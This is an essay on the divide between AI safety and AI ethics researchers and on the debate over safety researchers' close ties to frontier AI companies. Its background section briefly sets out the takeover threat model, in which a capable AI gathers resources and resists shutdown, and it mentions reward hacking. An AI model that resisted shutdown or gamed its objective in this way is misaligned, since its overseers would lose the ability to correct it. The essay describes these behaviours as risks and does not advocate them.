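# The case for close ties between AI safety researchers and AI companies, and the AI ethics critique of it

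## The two research communities and their ties to AI companies

Two groups of researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm. AI safety researchers work mainly on the risk that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. AI ethics researchers work mainly on harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Both groups have ties to the companies that build AI, but they disagree about whether safety researchers have grown too close to those companies.

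The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. People who feared an AI catastrophe helped found all three, and many safety researchers work at them today.

From outside, AI ethics and AI safety can look like one field. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took a year's leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, and that he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who has worked on both subjects, retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He calls the remark overly pointed, but with more truth in it than one might wish, and tells readers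 that his heart is on the safety side.

### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström sets out the argument that AI poses such a risk because people can build machines far better than humans at the things that matter for taking power, and may do so fairly soon. Unless the makers are careful about such a machine's goals, it may end up with ones that leave no room for human welfare. Almost any goal would also give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since it couldn't achieve the goal if it were switched off. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for solving it.

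The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made early versions of this argument. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace how it became a technical field through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the worry into five research problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise work they can't fully check. The paper's first author was Dario Amodei, then at Google and now the head of Anthropic, so company staff were already helping to shape the field's agenda.

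Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, has funded and staffed much of AI safety. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority, and extinction is about the worst thing that could happen to them. Roytburg and Miller say EA has heavily influenced the field, but this influence is easy to overstate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the belief that all safety practitioners are committed longtermists as one of the oversimplifications that persist because researchers in the two fields so rarely talk to each other (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

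AI ethics researchers explain the harms of AI differently from safety researchers. If a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher will tend to ask whether its developers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to ask whose past decisions the training data record, who gains from the product, and who is accountable to the women it turned away. Roytburg and Miller describe this as a contrast between control and justice. Ethics researchers therefore look more to regulation, legal responsibility, and giving the affected people a say in design.

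Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think the two communities are divided partly by a factual disagreement over the likelihood of an AI system that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects, among other things, how urgent the matter seems and whether the people raising the alarm seem sincere.

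The two communities also tend to have different values. Safety researchers put more weight on protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers on protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. They also see developers differently, which directly affects their relations with companies. Ethics researchers tend to hold developers responsible for what they build and to believe they could build it differently, while safety researchers tend to see them as partly trapped by competition and geopolitics. Bristow and his co-authors stress that these are tendencies, and that the field has more than two camps, which overlap considerably.

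### The quarrel over labels

Journalists and researchers have often described AI ethics as concerned with the "near term" and AI safety with the "long term". Bristow and colleagues find both labels inaccurate. Bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and systems that escape their developers' control may do serious damage within a decade, if they have not already begun to. The labels also imply a judgement, since they can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted and let safety researchers credit themselves with foresight.

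Häggström proposes abandoning the pair of labels because forecasts have shortened. As late as 2021, he writes, people tended to think that AI powerful enough to decide civilisation's future was decades away. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of about thirty years from 2020. By the middle of 2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years. Calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion. A reader who finds those forecasts absurd can still accept the point, because the label misdescribes when safety researchers themselves expect the trouble to come.

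The labels "safety" and "ethics" don't separate the two communities much better. Bristow and his co-authors point out that a person singled out by a biased policing system has a safety problem, and effective altruism and longtermism are positions in moral philosophy. They also have doubts about the term "alignment", because it can make an unfairly refused loan seem like only a technical mismatch and it leaves out the question of whose goals, interests or values the system should match.

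In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, which would include work on bias and privacy. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but still talk as though only catastrophe counted. They care about the definition because it affects who counts as an expert, which research gets funded, and whom politicians ask for advice. Their proposal has not displaced ordinary usage, and people on every side of the argument over company ties still use "safety" for the community that fears catastrophe and "ethics" for the one that studies the harms of deployed systems.

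The two communities publish separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 papers from the two fields engages with the other field, and 95.4% were classed as "disengagement." They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the class also includes technical papers that had no reason to mention the other field, because any paper that never mentions it gets the lowest score. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do so. Another 59 tried to join the two agendas.

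Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors stayed within one community, either safety or ethics, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, they sorted papers and authors by keyword, and by those keywords about half of the authors with two or more papers had written on both subjects. The communities may therefore be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

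### How fear of AI helped to found the companies

DeepMind was founded first, in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Another founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that as such systems come close, it might be best to pause efforts to improve performance and have the world's best mathematicians analyse the systems in minute detail. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to EA, collected these statements in a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay about why safety advocates do not fight AI companies. He guesses, while noting that this is speculation, that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the talent into a single careful team that could take its time checking its work because it had no close rivals.

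Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI the next year, partly in response to that purchase, according to a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Musk and Altman presented Google's ownership of DeepMind as dangerous corporate control of AI, and their own venture, which began as a non-profit, as work for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founding statement, as Alexander quotes it, mentioned both the promise of human-level AI and "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly".

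People who work on AI policy use the term "race dynamic" for competition in which each developer cuts safety work for fear that a rival will overtake it. If Alexander's guess about DeepMind is right, its founders wanted to avoid such a race. He thinks the arrival of OpenAI, a second company with a safety motive, probably started one.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-focused laboratory. Olson writes that Amodei thought OpenAI had become too commercial, while Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. Both could be true. According to Alexander, most of a $580 million funding round for Anthropic came from effective altruists and from rationalists, members of an overlapping online community devoted to clear reasoning. He concludes that people in the safety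 movement keep starting AI companies and leading investment in them.

Alexander is sympathetic to that movement, and much of his evidence comes from founders' public statements. These are good evidence of what the founders professed but weaker evidence of their motives, because such statements also help to attract staff and investors.

### Where safety researchers work now

Safety researchers work inside the frontier developers, in universities, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in non-profits such as METR, which tests what new models can do. Nobody has a reliable count of them. The companies declined to give Olson staff figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000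 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, or roughly one in thirty. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered its own figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the count materially understated the number of staff whose daily job is to reduce risk from advanced AI. The method could have made the count too low or too high. A search of public profiles misses people who say little about their work, but Glass.ai also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It also defined "safety" broadly. The 373 include people who protect systems from intruders or users from mental harm, so the number who work on catastrophic risk is presumably smaller.

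By contrast, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found that 70.9% of the 93 researchers it surveyed across both fields worked in academia. Its sample came mostly from attendees of a single conference, so the figure cannot establish what share of either field works in academia or at companies.

Safety research also lacks a peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work often appears as a preprint or a blog post. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to build the safety half of their collection partly from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, while for the ethics half they could use the proceedings of two conferences.

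### AI ethics and its own insiders

AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society. Bo and colleagues write that it gained momentum once deployed AI systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Much of the documentation came from audits, in which outsiders test a system and compare its errors across groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica audited software that American courts used to score defendants, and reported that its mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. The software's maker disputed the analysis. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

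The field's two main conferences, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and FAccT, both date from 2018. FAccT, which stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, was originally called FAT* and built on earlier workshops on fairness in machine learning and ethics in language processing. Its organisers announced that the first meeting, at New York University in February 2018, would bring together more than 450 researchers, policymakers and practitioners. By July 2025 FAccT had published 942 papers and AIES 833.

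Company employees took part in the AI ethics community almost from the start. ACM FAccT lists danah boyd of Microsoft Research as a general chair of its 2019 conference. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company dismissed her in December 2020 (Google says she resigned). Some in the field have worried about capture, in which an industry's money, jobs or access sways the people meant to check it. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) applies this concern to FAccT itself, and opens with a list of scandals that includes sales of surveillance systems to authoritarian regimes.

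Researchers have continued to move to AI companies. In June, Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had left academia for Google DeepMind. Kasirzadeh is one of the two researchers who mapped the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

Both communities have had people inside the companies. Many safety researchers close to effective altruism think alignment depends on good relations with the companies building the most capable systems. Critics, many of them from AI ethics, respond that these relations become an excuse to neglect bias, military use and harm to workers. A third group shares the safety researchers' fear of catastrophe but thinks close ties to the companies make it more likely.

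## The case for good relations with frontier developers

Scott Alexander set out the case for staying on good terms with AI companies in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the August 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay in which he also traced how safety advocates came to found those companies. He wrote it to answer the question readers asked him most often about AI safety: if people in the movement think AI could end the world, why don't they treat the companies building it the way environmentalists treat oil companies?

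His own answer made him uneasy. He asks readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace are two branches of one profession, everyone goes to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI in 2022 looked like that to him, because two of the biggest safety teams worked at the two biggest developers, DeepMind and OpenAI. He guessed that people at those companies saw no conflict between building AI and making it safe, just as there is none between building planes and stopping them from crashing. But many safety researchers believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligent system. They thought the best hope was to delay such a system until somebody did, which would make a friend's new job advancing AI bad news.

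The hostile strategy he considered was limited to social disapproval and campaigning for regulation, and it ruled out anything violent or illegal. He accepted that regulation can stop an industry, citing the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. But he worried that pressure would slow the wrong companies.

### Who would lead if the careful companies slowed down

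Alexander begins by arguing that companies racing to be first will fund the basic safety work their products need to function, but will have little time for more distant or theoretical problems. A single team with a clear lead, as DeepMind's founders may have hoped to be, could wait to release anything until it was confident it was safe. He therefore wants the leading teams to stay ahead, provided they are the careful ones.

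He says in one sentence, without argument, that such a leader would also be good for algorithmic fairness and transparent decision-making. The claim is plausible in that a company with no rival close behind could spend months checking whether its hiring program marks women down. But the extra time helps only if the company already wants to check, and an ethics researcher would ask who could make an unwilling company do it.

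Next he considers a campaign to shame AI companies, modelled on climate activism. He argues that it would do the most damage to the companies that are easiest to shame. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety was part of the culture and people took the AI safety movement's arguments seriously. Their leaders might be persuaded to slow down, or their employees might grumble and quit. Either way, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety.

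Alexander asks whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if that took extra time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, had said that AI would be fine and that warnings about existential risk were irresponsible. Alexander says the dates are made up and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of research could produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

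Regulation that slowed every company at once would avoid the problem, and Alexander is more open to it than his title suggests. He imagines safety advocates forming a coalition with campaigners for algorithmic fairness, trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who distrust technology. He also imagines rules that let only three big companies research artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at about the human level, and only if they do it slowly. Those companies would welcome the protection from competitors. Alexander, who calls himself a sort of libertarian, hates the idea but would accept it if nothing else worked. He calls this route "company-approved regulatory capture", and critics accuse the safety movement of helping to bring about something close to it.

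American rules wouldn't bind China, though, so he adds another option to his question, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048. He thinks an agreement with China sounds very hard. When he said this to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

### What hostility would cost

The rest of Alexander's case is about what the safety movement gets from AI companies. He describes the companies and the alignment community as allies, and asks whether the community should keep the alliance or betray it.

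The AI companies employed safety teams, funded them well and gave them access to the newest models. One proponent of close ties insists that these teams did good work and weren't window-dressing. Outside researchers often can't run the same experiments, because the companies own the most capable models. If the AI safety movement became hostile to the companies, it might lose these teams, their funding and their access to the models.

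It might also lose future recruits. Safety research needs people who understand AI, and most of those who aren't already in the field are students, academics or contributors to open-source projects. Alexander thought they were neutral or mildly positive about safety. They also generally like AI research, so they might come to see a movement that tried to prevent it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life.

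Finally, friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures. Alexander knew of a team trying to get every developer to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. He also thought other friendly companies might be persuaded to join if Hassabis ever acted on his idea of a pause. Alexander judged the argument for betrayal "pretty slim" because he thought betrayal would hurt the companies closest to safety researchers, barely affect the others, and sacrifice these advantages.

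Each advantage depends on the companies' continuing goodwill. A researcher who believes that open criticism would end her access to a model has a reason to criticise less, so the facts that support Alexander's conclusion also support the worry about capture. He doesn't discuss this, but he admits that he couldn't find out what the longer-term plan was. People in AI policy told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

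### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the argument about delay works and where it can fail. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a careful developer builds superintelligence in 2040 with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careless developer would run a 30% risk in the same year, but each year of delay gives alignment researchers more time and cuts that risk by 5% of its value. If the careless developer gets there *n* years after 2040, the risk is:

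30% × 0.95ⁿ

With Alexander's four-year gap, the risk comes to 24.4%. In that case the campaign slows AI down but makes catastrophe more likely, because the extra research doesn't offset the risk added by a worse developer. The two effects cancel out when 0.95ⁿ equals two-thirds, which takes a delay of about eight years. With his alternative gap of thirty years, the risk falls to 6.4%, far lower than it would have been without the campaign.

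| Effect of pressure | Who builds it first | Delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful developer | 0 years | 20% |
| Careful developer slows but stays ahead | Careful developer | 3 years | 17.1% |
| Careful developer loses its lead | Careless developer | 4 years | 24.4% |
| Careful developer loses its lead | Careless developer | 8 years | 19.9% |
| Careful developer loses its lead | Careless developer | 30 years | 6.4% |

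The second row applies the same 5% a year to the careful developer. If its nearest rival is four years behind, it can take three more years and still arrive first, which lowers the risk. With these numbers, pressure does harm only if it makes the careful developer lose first place.

The result also depends heavily on how much each year of research reduces the risk. If each year cut it by 10%, a four-year delay would bring the careless developer's risk down to 19.7%, and pressure would be slightly better. If each year cut it by only 2%, pressure would need to cause a twenty-year delay. Nobody has measured this rate, so a person's view of pressure may depend on an unstated guess about it.

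The calculation leaves out present harms, including those to the people a biased hiring program turns away before 2040, the workers who label its training data, and anyone killed with the help of a military system. The careful developer is careful about catastrophe, and might be better or worse than its rivals on these other harms. An AI ethics researcher could therefore accept every figure in the table and still reject the conclusion.

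A safety researcher could reply that these harms are too small to change the result. If catastrophe means extinction, one percentage point of risk in a world of about 8 billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. But this reply holds only if the difference in risk between careful and careless developers is whole percentage points. If it were a thousandth of a point, the same calculation would give 80,000 expected deaths, and harms from deployed systems could easily outweigh that. The two communities disagree about how likely catastrophe is, so they would fill in the table very differently.

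### When to spend a lead

Alexander returned to the subject in early 2023, after OpenAI promised in a statement to be more cautious as AI approached human level. In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he tried to work out how a company could honestly promise this and still move at full speed.

He reconstructs an argument that a company can use its lead only once. If the careful developers are two years ahead and stop for two years now, alignment researchers get two more years to study how to keep chatbots from saying bad words. If they wait until just before dangerous systems arrive, researchers can use those two years to study how to keep such systems from inventing superweapons, which is far more valuable. So the careful developers should keep racing now and slow down later.

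He also describes an argument about computing power. Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, and further progress then depends on enormous computers, which take time to pay for and are hard to hide. Slow research leaves those improvements undiscovered, so a system somewhat smarter than people might find them and make itself vastly smarter before anyone noticed.

Alexander doubted both arguments. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and small start-ups had matched its image generator. In his view, the research had given nobody a commanding lead and had only brought the danger closer. Alignment researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing models. The plan also needs companies to become highly responsible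 just when their products are most valuable.

These doubts weaken the argument of his 2022 essay, which depended on careful companies having a lead worth protecting. He still didn't recommend hostility. He expected the movement to thank OpenAI for its promises, help turn them into firm commitments, and try to hold the company to them.

### Rohin Shah's reply to proposals for a slowdown

Some people who fear catastrophe also opposed the 2022 essay. For example, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the picture of an arms race. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, then gave his own reasons for doubting that a slowdown would help, even if one were possible.

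Shah expects efforts to slow AI to penalise safety-conscious companies most. This is similar to Alexander's point about shame, but here the penalty comes from the law. Suppose public concern leads to limits on computing power for companies that are building AGI. The limits would apply to a company that openly says it is building AGI and has a team working on the dangers, but a company that scoffs at the whole idea could avoid them by saying it is only making powerful tools. If Shah is right, regulation might not be the way out Alexander hoped for, at least when it depends on how companies describe themselves. A rule that applied to every system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be harder to avoid in this way.

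Shah also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, so a later project could make a much bigger jump and a misaligned system could take over more easily. His last reason, which he presented as personal, is that he has limited time and would rather spend it on alignment techniques than on trying to prevent AGI. He works for one of the companies a slowdown would affect, so his argument should be checked carefully, but the loophole he describes would exist no matter who pointed it out.

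### 80,000 Hours' advice on working inside

For an individual researcher, good relations with the companies can mean taking a job at one. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has advised many people on that choice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) gives the organisation's current recommendation as "it's complicated".

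80,000 Hours thinks that some jobs at these companies are among the best for reducing the risk of catastrophe. They include alignment research, protecting models from theft, and designing the rules under which a company tests and releases its systems. Staff may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside the companies. It adds that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. Its case is stronger than Alexander's because it doesn't depend on the company being good.

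80,000 Hours thinks, however, that most roles at a frontier developer, including sales, fundraising and communications, mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous systems closer. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the company presumably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and that person would do more harm than a replacement.

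Much of the page is about how a job might change the person who takes it. Employees can come to see the risks as smaller because their colleagues do, rather than for good reasons, and high pay can make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

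80,000 Hours has become less enthusiastic about working at leading AI companies. An earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, said that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risk, where the current summary says "some roles". The earlier version also listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage. The current version omits this and says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

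80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier developers that they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". Its examples of people who used theirs include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Close ties with a company can therefore also supply government with people who later check that company.

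### Anthropic, Karnofsky and the careful developer

80,000 Hours also discusses whether a whole company could be "a huge force for good". A responsible frontier developer might set an example on safety rules, share its research, warn the world if it found its own systems dangerous, and lobby for useful laws. It might also use early AI systems to help make later ones safe, or buy or merge with another project to stop a dangerous release. As evidence that other companies follow such examples, 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year, apparently under its influence.

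All of this depends on the company staying near the frontier of AI development, or at least works better if it does. The company therefore has to keep building powerful systems while giving enough priority to reducing risk, which 80,000 Hours calls a tightrope that looks difficult to walk.

For more on what companies can do, it refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky, and a note there discloses his connections. He co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasons for wanting a careful developer to succeed don't depend on who gives them, but readers judging whether a particular company is careful enough should know that one of the best-known writers on the question has a family financial interest in the answer.

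Karnofsky is also listed as an author of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) admit that it is peculiar for a company to build a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, and they call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Commercial success is part of the plan because it pays for research on the newest models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

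The bet assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. If Anthropic's products make rivals hurry, powerful AI comes sooner, and Anthropic's presence should be compared with a slower race rather than with a less careful company in its place. The passage in the constitution doesn't address this possibility.

Amodei (2026) describes the strategy in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that calls it a "middle way". He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can be careful and still make money, so that developers compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the people who build AI can change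 the odds of disaster, for instance by testing safeguards and holding back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

Amodei also explains how the competition is supposed to work, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, but rival companies could confirm or deny his account.

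The blogger points out that, as Amodei himself admits, a company can set an example for others without being in first place. This departs from Alexander's argument, because losing the lead is a disaster if a careful developer does good mainly by being first. A developer that does good through an example others copy can slow down somewhat, and Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

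### A shared goal as the explanation

Alexander explains the closeness between safety researchers and developers as a sensible strategy. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offers a simpler explanation, which is that they want the same thing. On this view, both think humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They differ mainly over how hard it will be to align AGI.

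The post sorts environmentalists into three kinds. Some want an economy that uses less energy. Others want plenty of energy from cleaner sources, such as solar or nuclear power. A third group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them less harmful, with pipelines that leak less or filters on coal plants. Someone in this third group might well go to an oil company's parties, or design safer pipelines and then start a fracking company. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are like this third group, so it isn't surprised when they work for AI companies or found new ones.

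It calls for more people who care about long-term progress but don't accept that AGI is inevitable. With each hope for AGI, such as curing disease or living longer, they could ask whether working on the problem directly would be better.

Safety researchers might share the developers' hopes and also have good strategic reasons to stay friendly. A strategic friendship should weaken when the companies stop delivering what Alexander listed, but one based on a shared goal should survive a good deal of disappointment. The shared goal also helps explain why AI ethics researchers, many of whom never wanted AGI, find the arrangement so strange.

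### Which premises evidence can test

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a chance of extinction against harm that is already happening, or whether a utopia built with AGI is worth wanting. The following premises are factual, so evidence could support or weaken them.

- Pressure slows careful companies more than careless ones. The test is which companies changed their plans after protests, resignations or new laws.
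- Companies with a safety culture behave more carefully than the others, and go on doing so when it costs them money.
- Care doesn't cost a company its lead. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to a later piece by Alexander, suggests that it might, because outside evaluators and extra rules slow down everyone who has to work with them.
- A developer can win a lead and keep it. Alexander saw little sign of this in 2023. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from everyone else. Even so, two companies at the front can still race each other.
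- Each year of delay lowers the risk. This is the hardest premise to test, since it requires comparing progress in alignment with progress in what AI can do.
- China would carry on if American companies slowed down. Alberto reports that a Chinese newspaper, the Global Times, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown too. Their reactions show that agreement is hard, but not how quickly Chinese developers would catch up.
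- Access to models and money depends on friendliness. If so, researchers who criticise a company in public should tend to lose both.
- AI researchers would turn against safety work if its advocates fought the companies. Surveys taken before and after public campaigns could show this.
- Friendly companies will accept limits on themselves. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do so too. The test is whether the evaluators get that access, and whether either company holds back a model because of what they find.

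## The charge that these relations excuse neglect of present harms

Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the safety movement, was working at Google when she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. According to TIME, she and her co-authors argued that these models were biased because developers had chosen to put speed ahead of safety. Google demanded that she take her name off the paper. She refused and lost her job. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does AI research outside the big companies.

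Gebru and her co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings together likely words without understanding them.

In the Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described EA as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence in Silicon Valley. Journalists were then covering EA's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had just gone bankrupt. Gebru thought they had paid too little attention to EA's influence over AI research, where she said it was creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

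Scott Alexander, whose sympathies are opposite to Gebru's, also thinks that a company with a safety motive probably started the AI race. He sees this as a mistake by people who had good reason to be afraid, while Gebru puts "AI safety" in quotation marks.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against existential risks, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's central passage, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in support.

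Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. DAIR (2023) published their reply three days later. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products that enriched a few, that synthetic media was spreading, and that power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

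They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, including workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs and artists whose work companies had taken. Above all, they rejected the idea, on which Anthropic's bet depends, that AI development is a race in which people can choose only how fast to run. They saw it as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change.

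Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper and is a former head of ethical AI research at Google, objected to the letter's priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also thought the letter's account of AI served FLI's supporters. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI.

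A second statement, one sentence long, followed in May. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the March letter, it did not ask companies to stop anything, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any plans.

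These exchanges, and the academic work around them, contain four separate complaints about good relations between safety researchers and companies:

- Safety talk makes the companies look responsible.
- It decides what researchers study and what governments regulate.
- It takes money and talented people away from work on present harms.
- Researchers who need a company's goodwill stay silent about bias, military contracts and workers.

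Any one of these could be true while the others were false.

### Legitimacy for the companies

When an AI company warns that its machines may become powerful enough to end humanity, it also advertises them. An oil company that warned about climate change would look more responsible, but the warning wouldn't make anyone want its oil. DAIR makes a related point about blame in its reply. It argues that language exaggerating what a system can do encourages people to trust its outputs and presents the system as the one acting, when the builders are accountable. If a hiring program marks women down, for example, its developer would much rather discuss how future AI might behave than its own choice of training data.

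A warning from a chief executive alone might look self-serving. When independent safety researchers sign the same statement, they make him more credible.

Alignment research may also bring a company credit it hasn't earned. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* suggests that much of this research, despite the talk of extinction, is solving the old problem of building a product people will pay for. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is safer and also easier to sell. The work may be useful, but on this view it is ordinary product development, and a company deserves no special trust for doing it.

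The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current systems. This pattern fits the complaint, and a company that cared mainly about its reputation might well make the same choice. But technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs at the time, so the cuts alone don't establish a motive.

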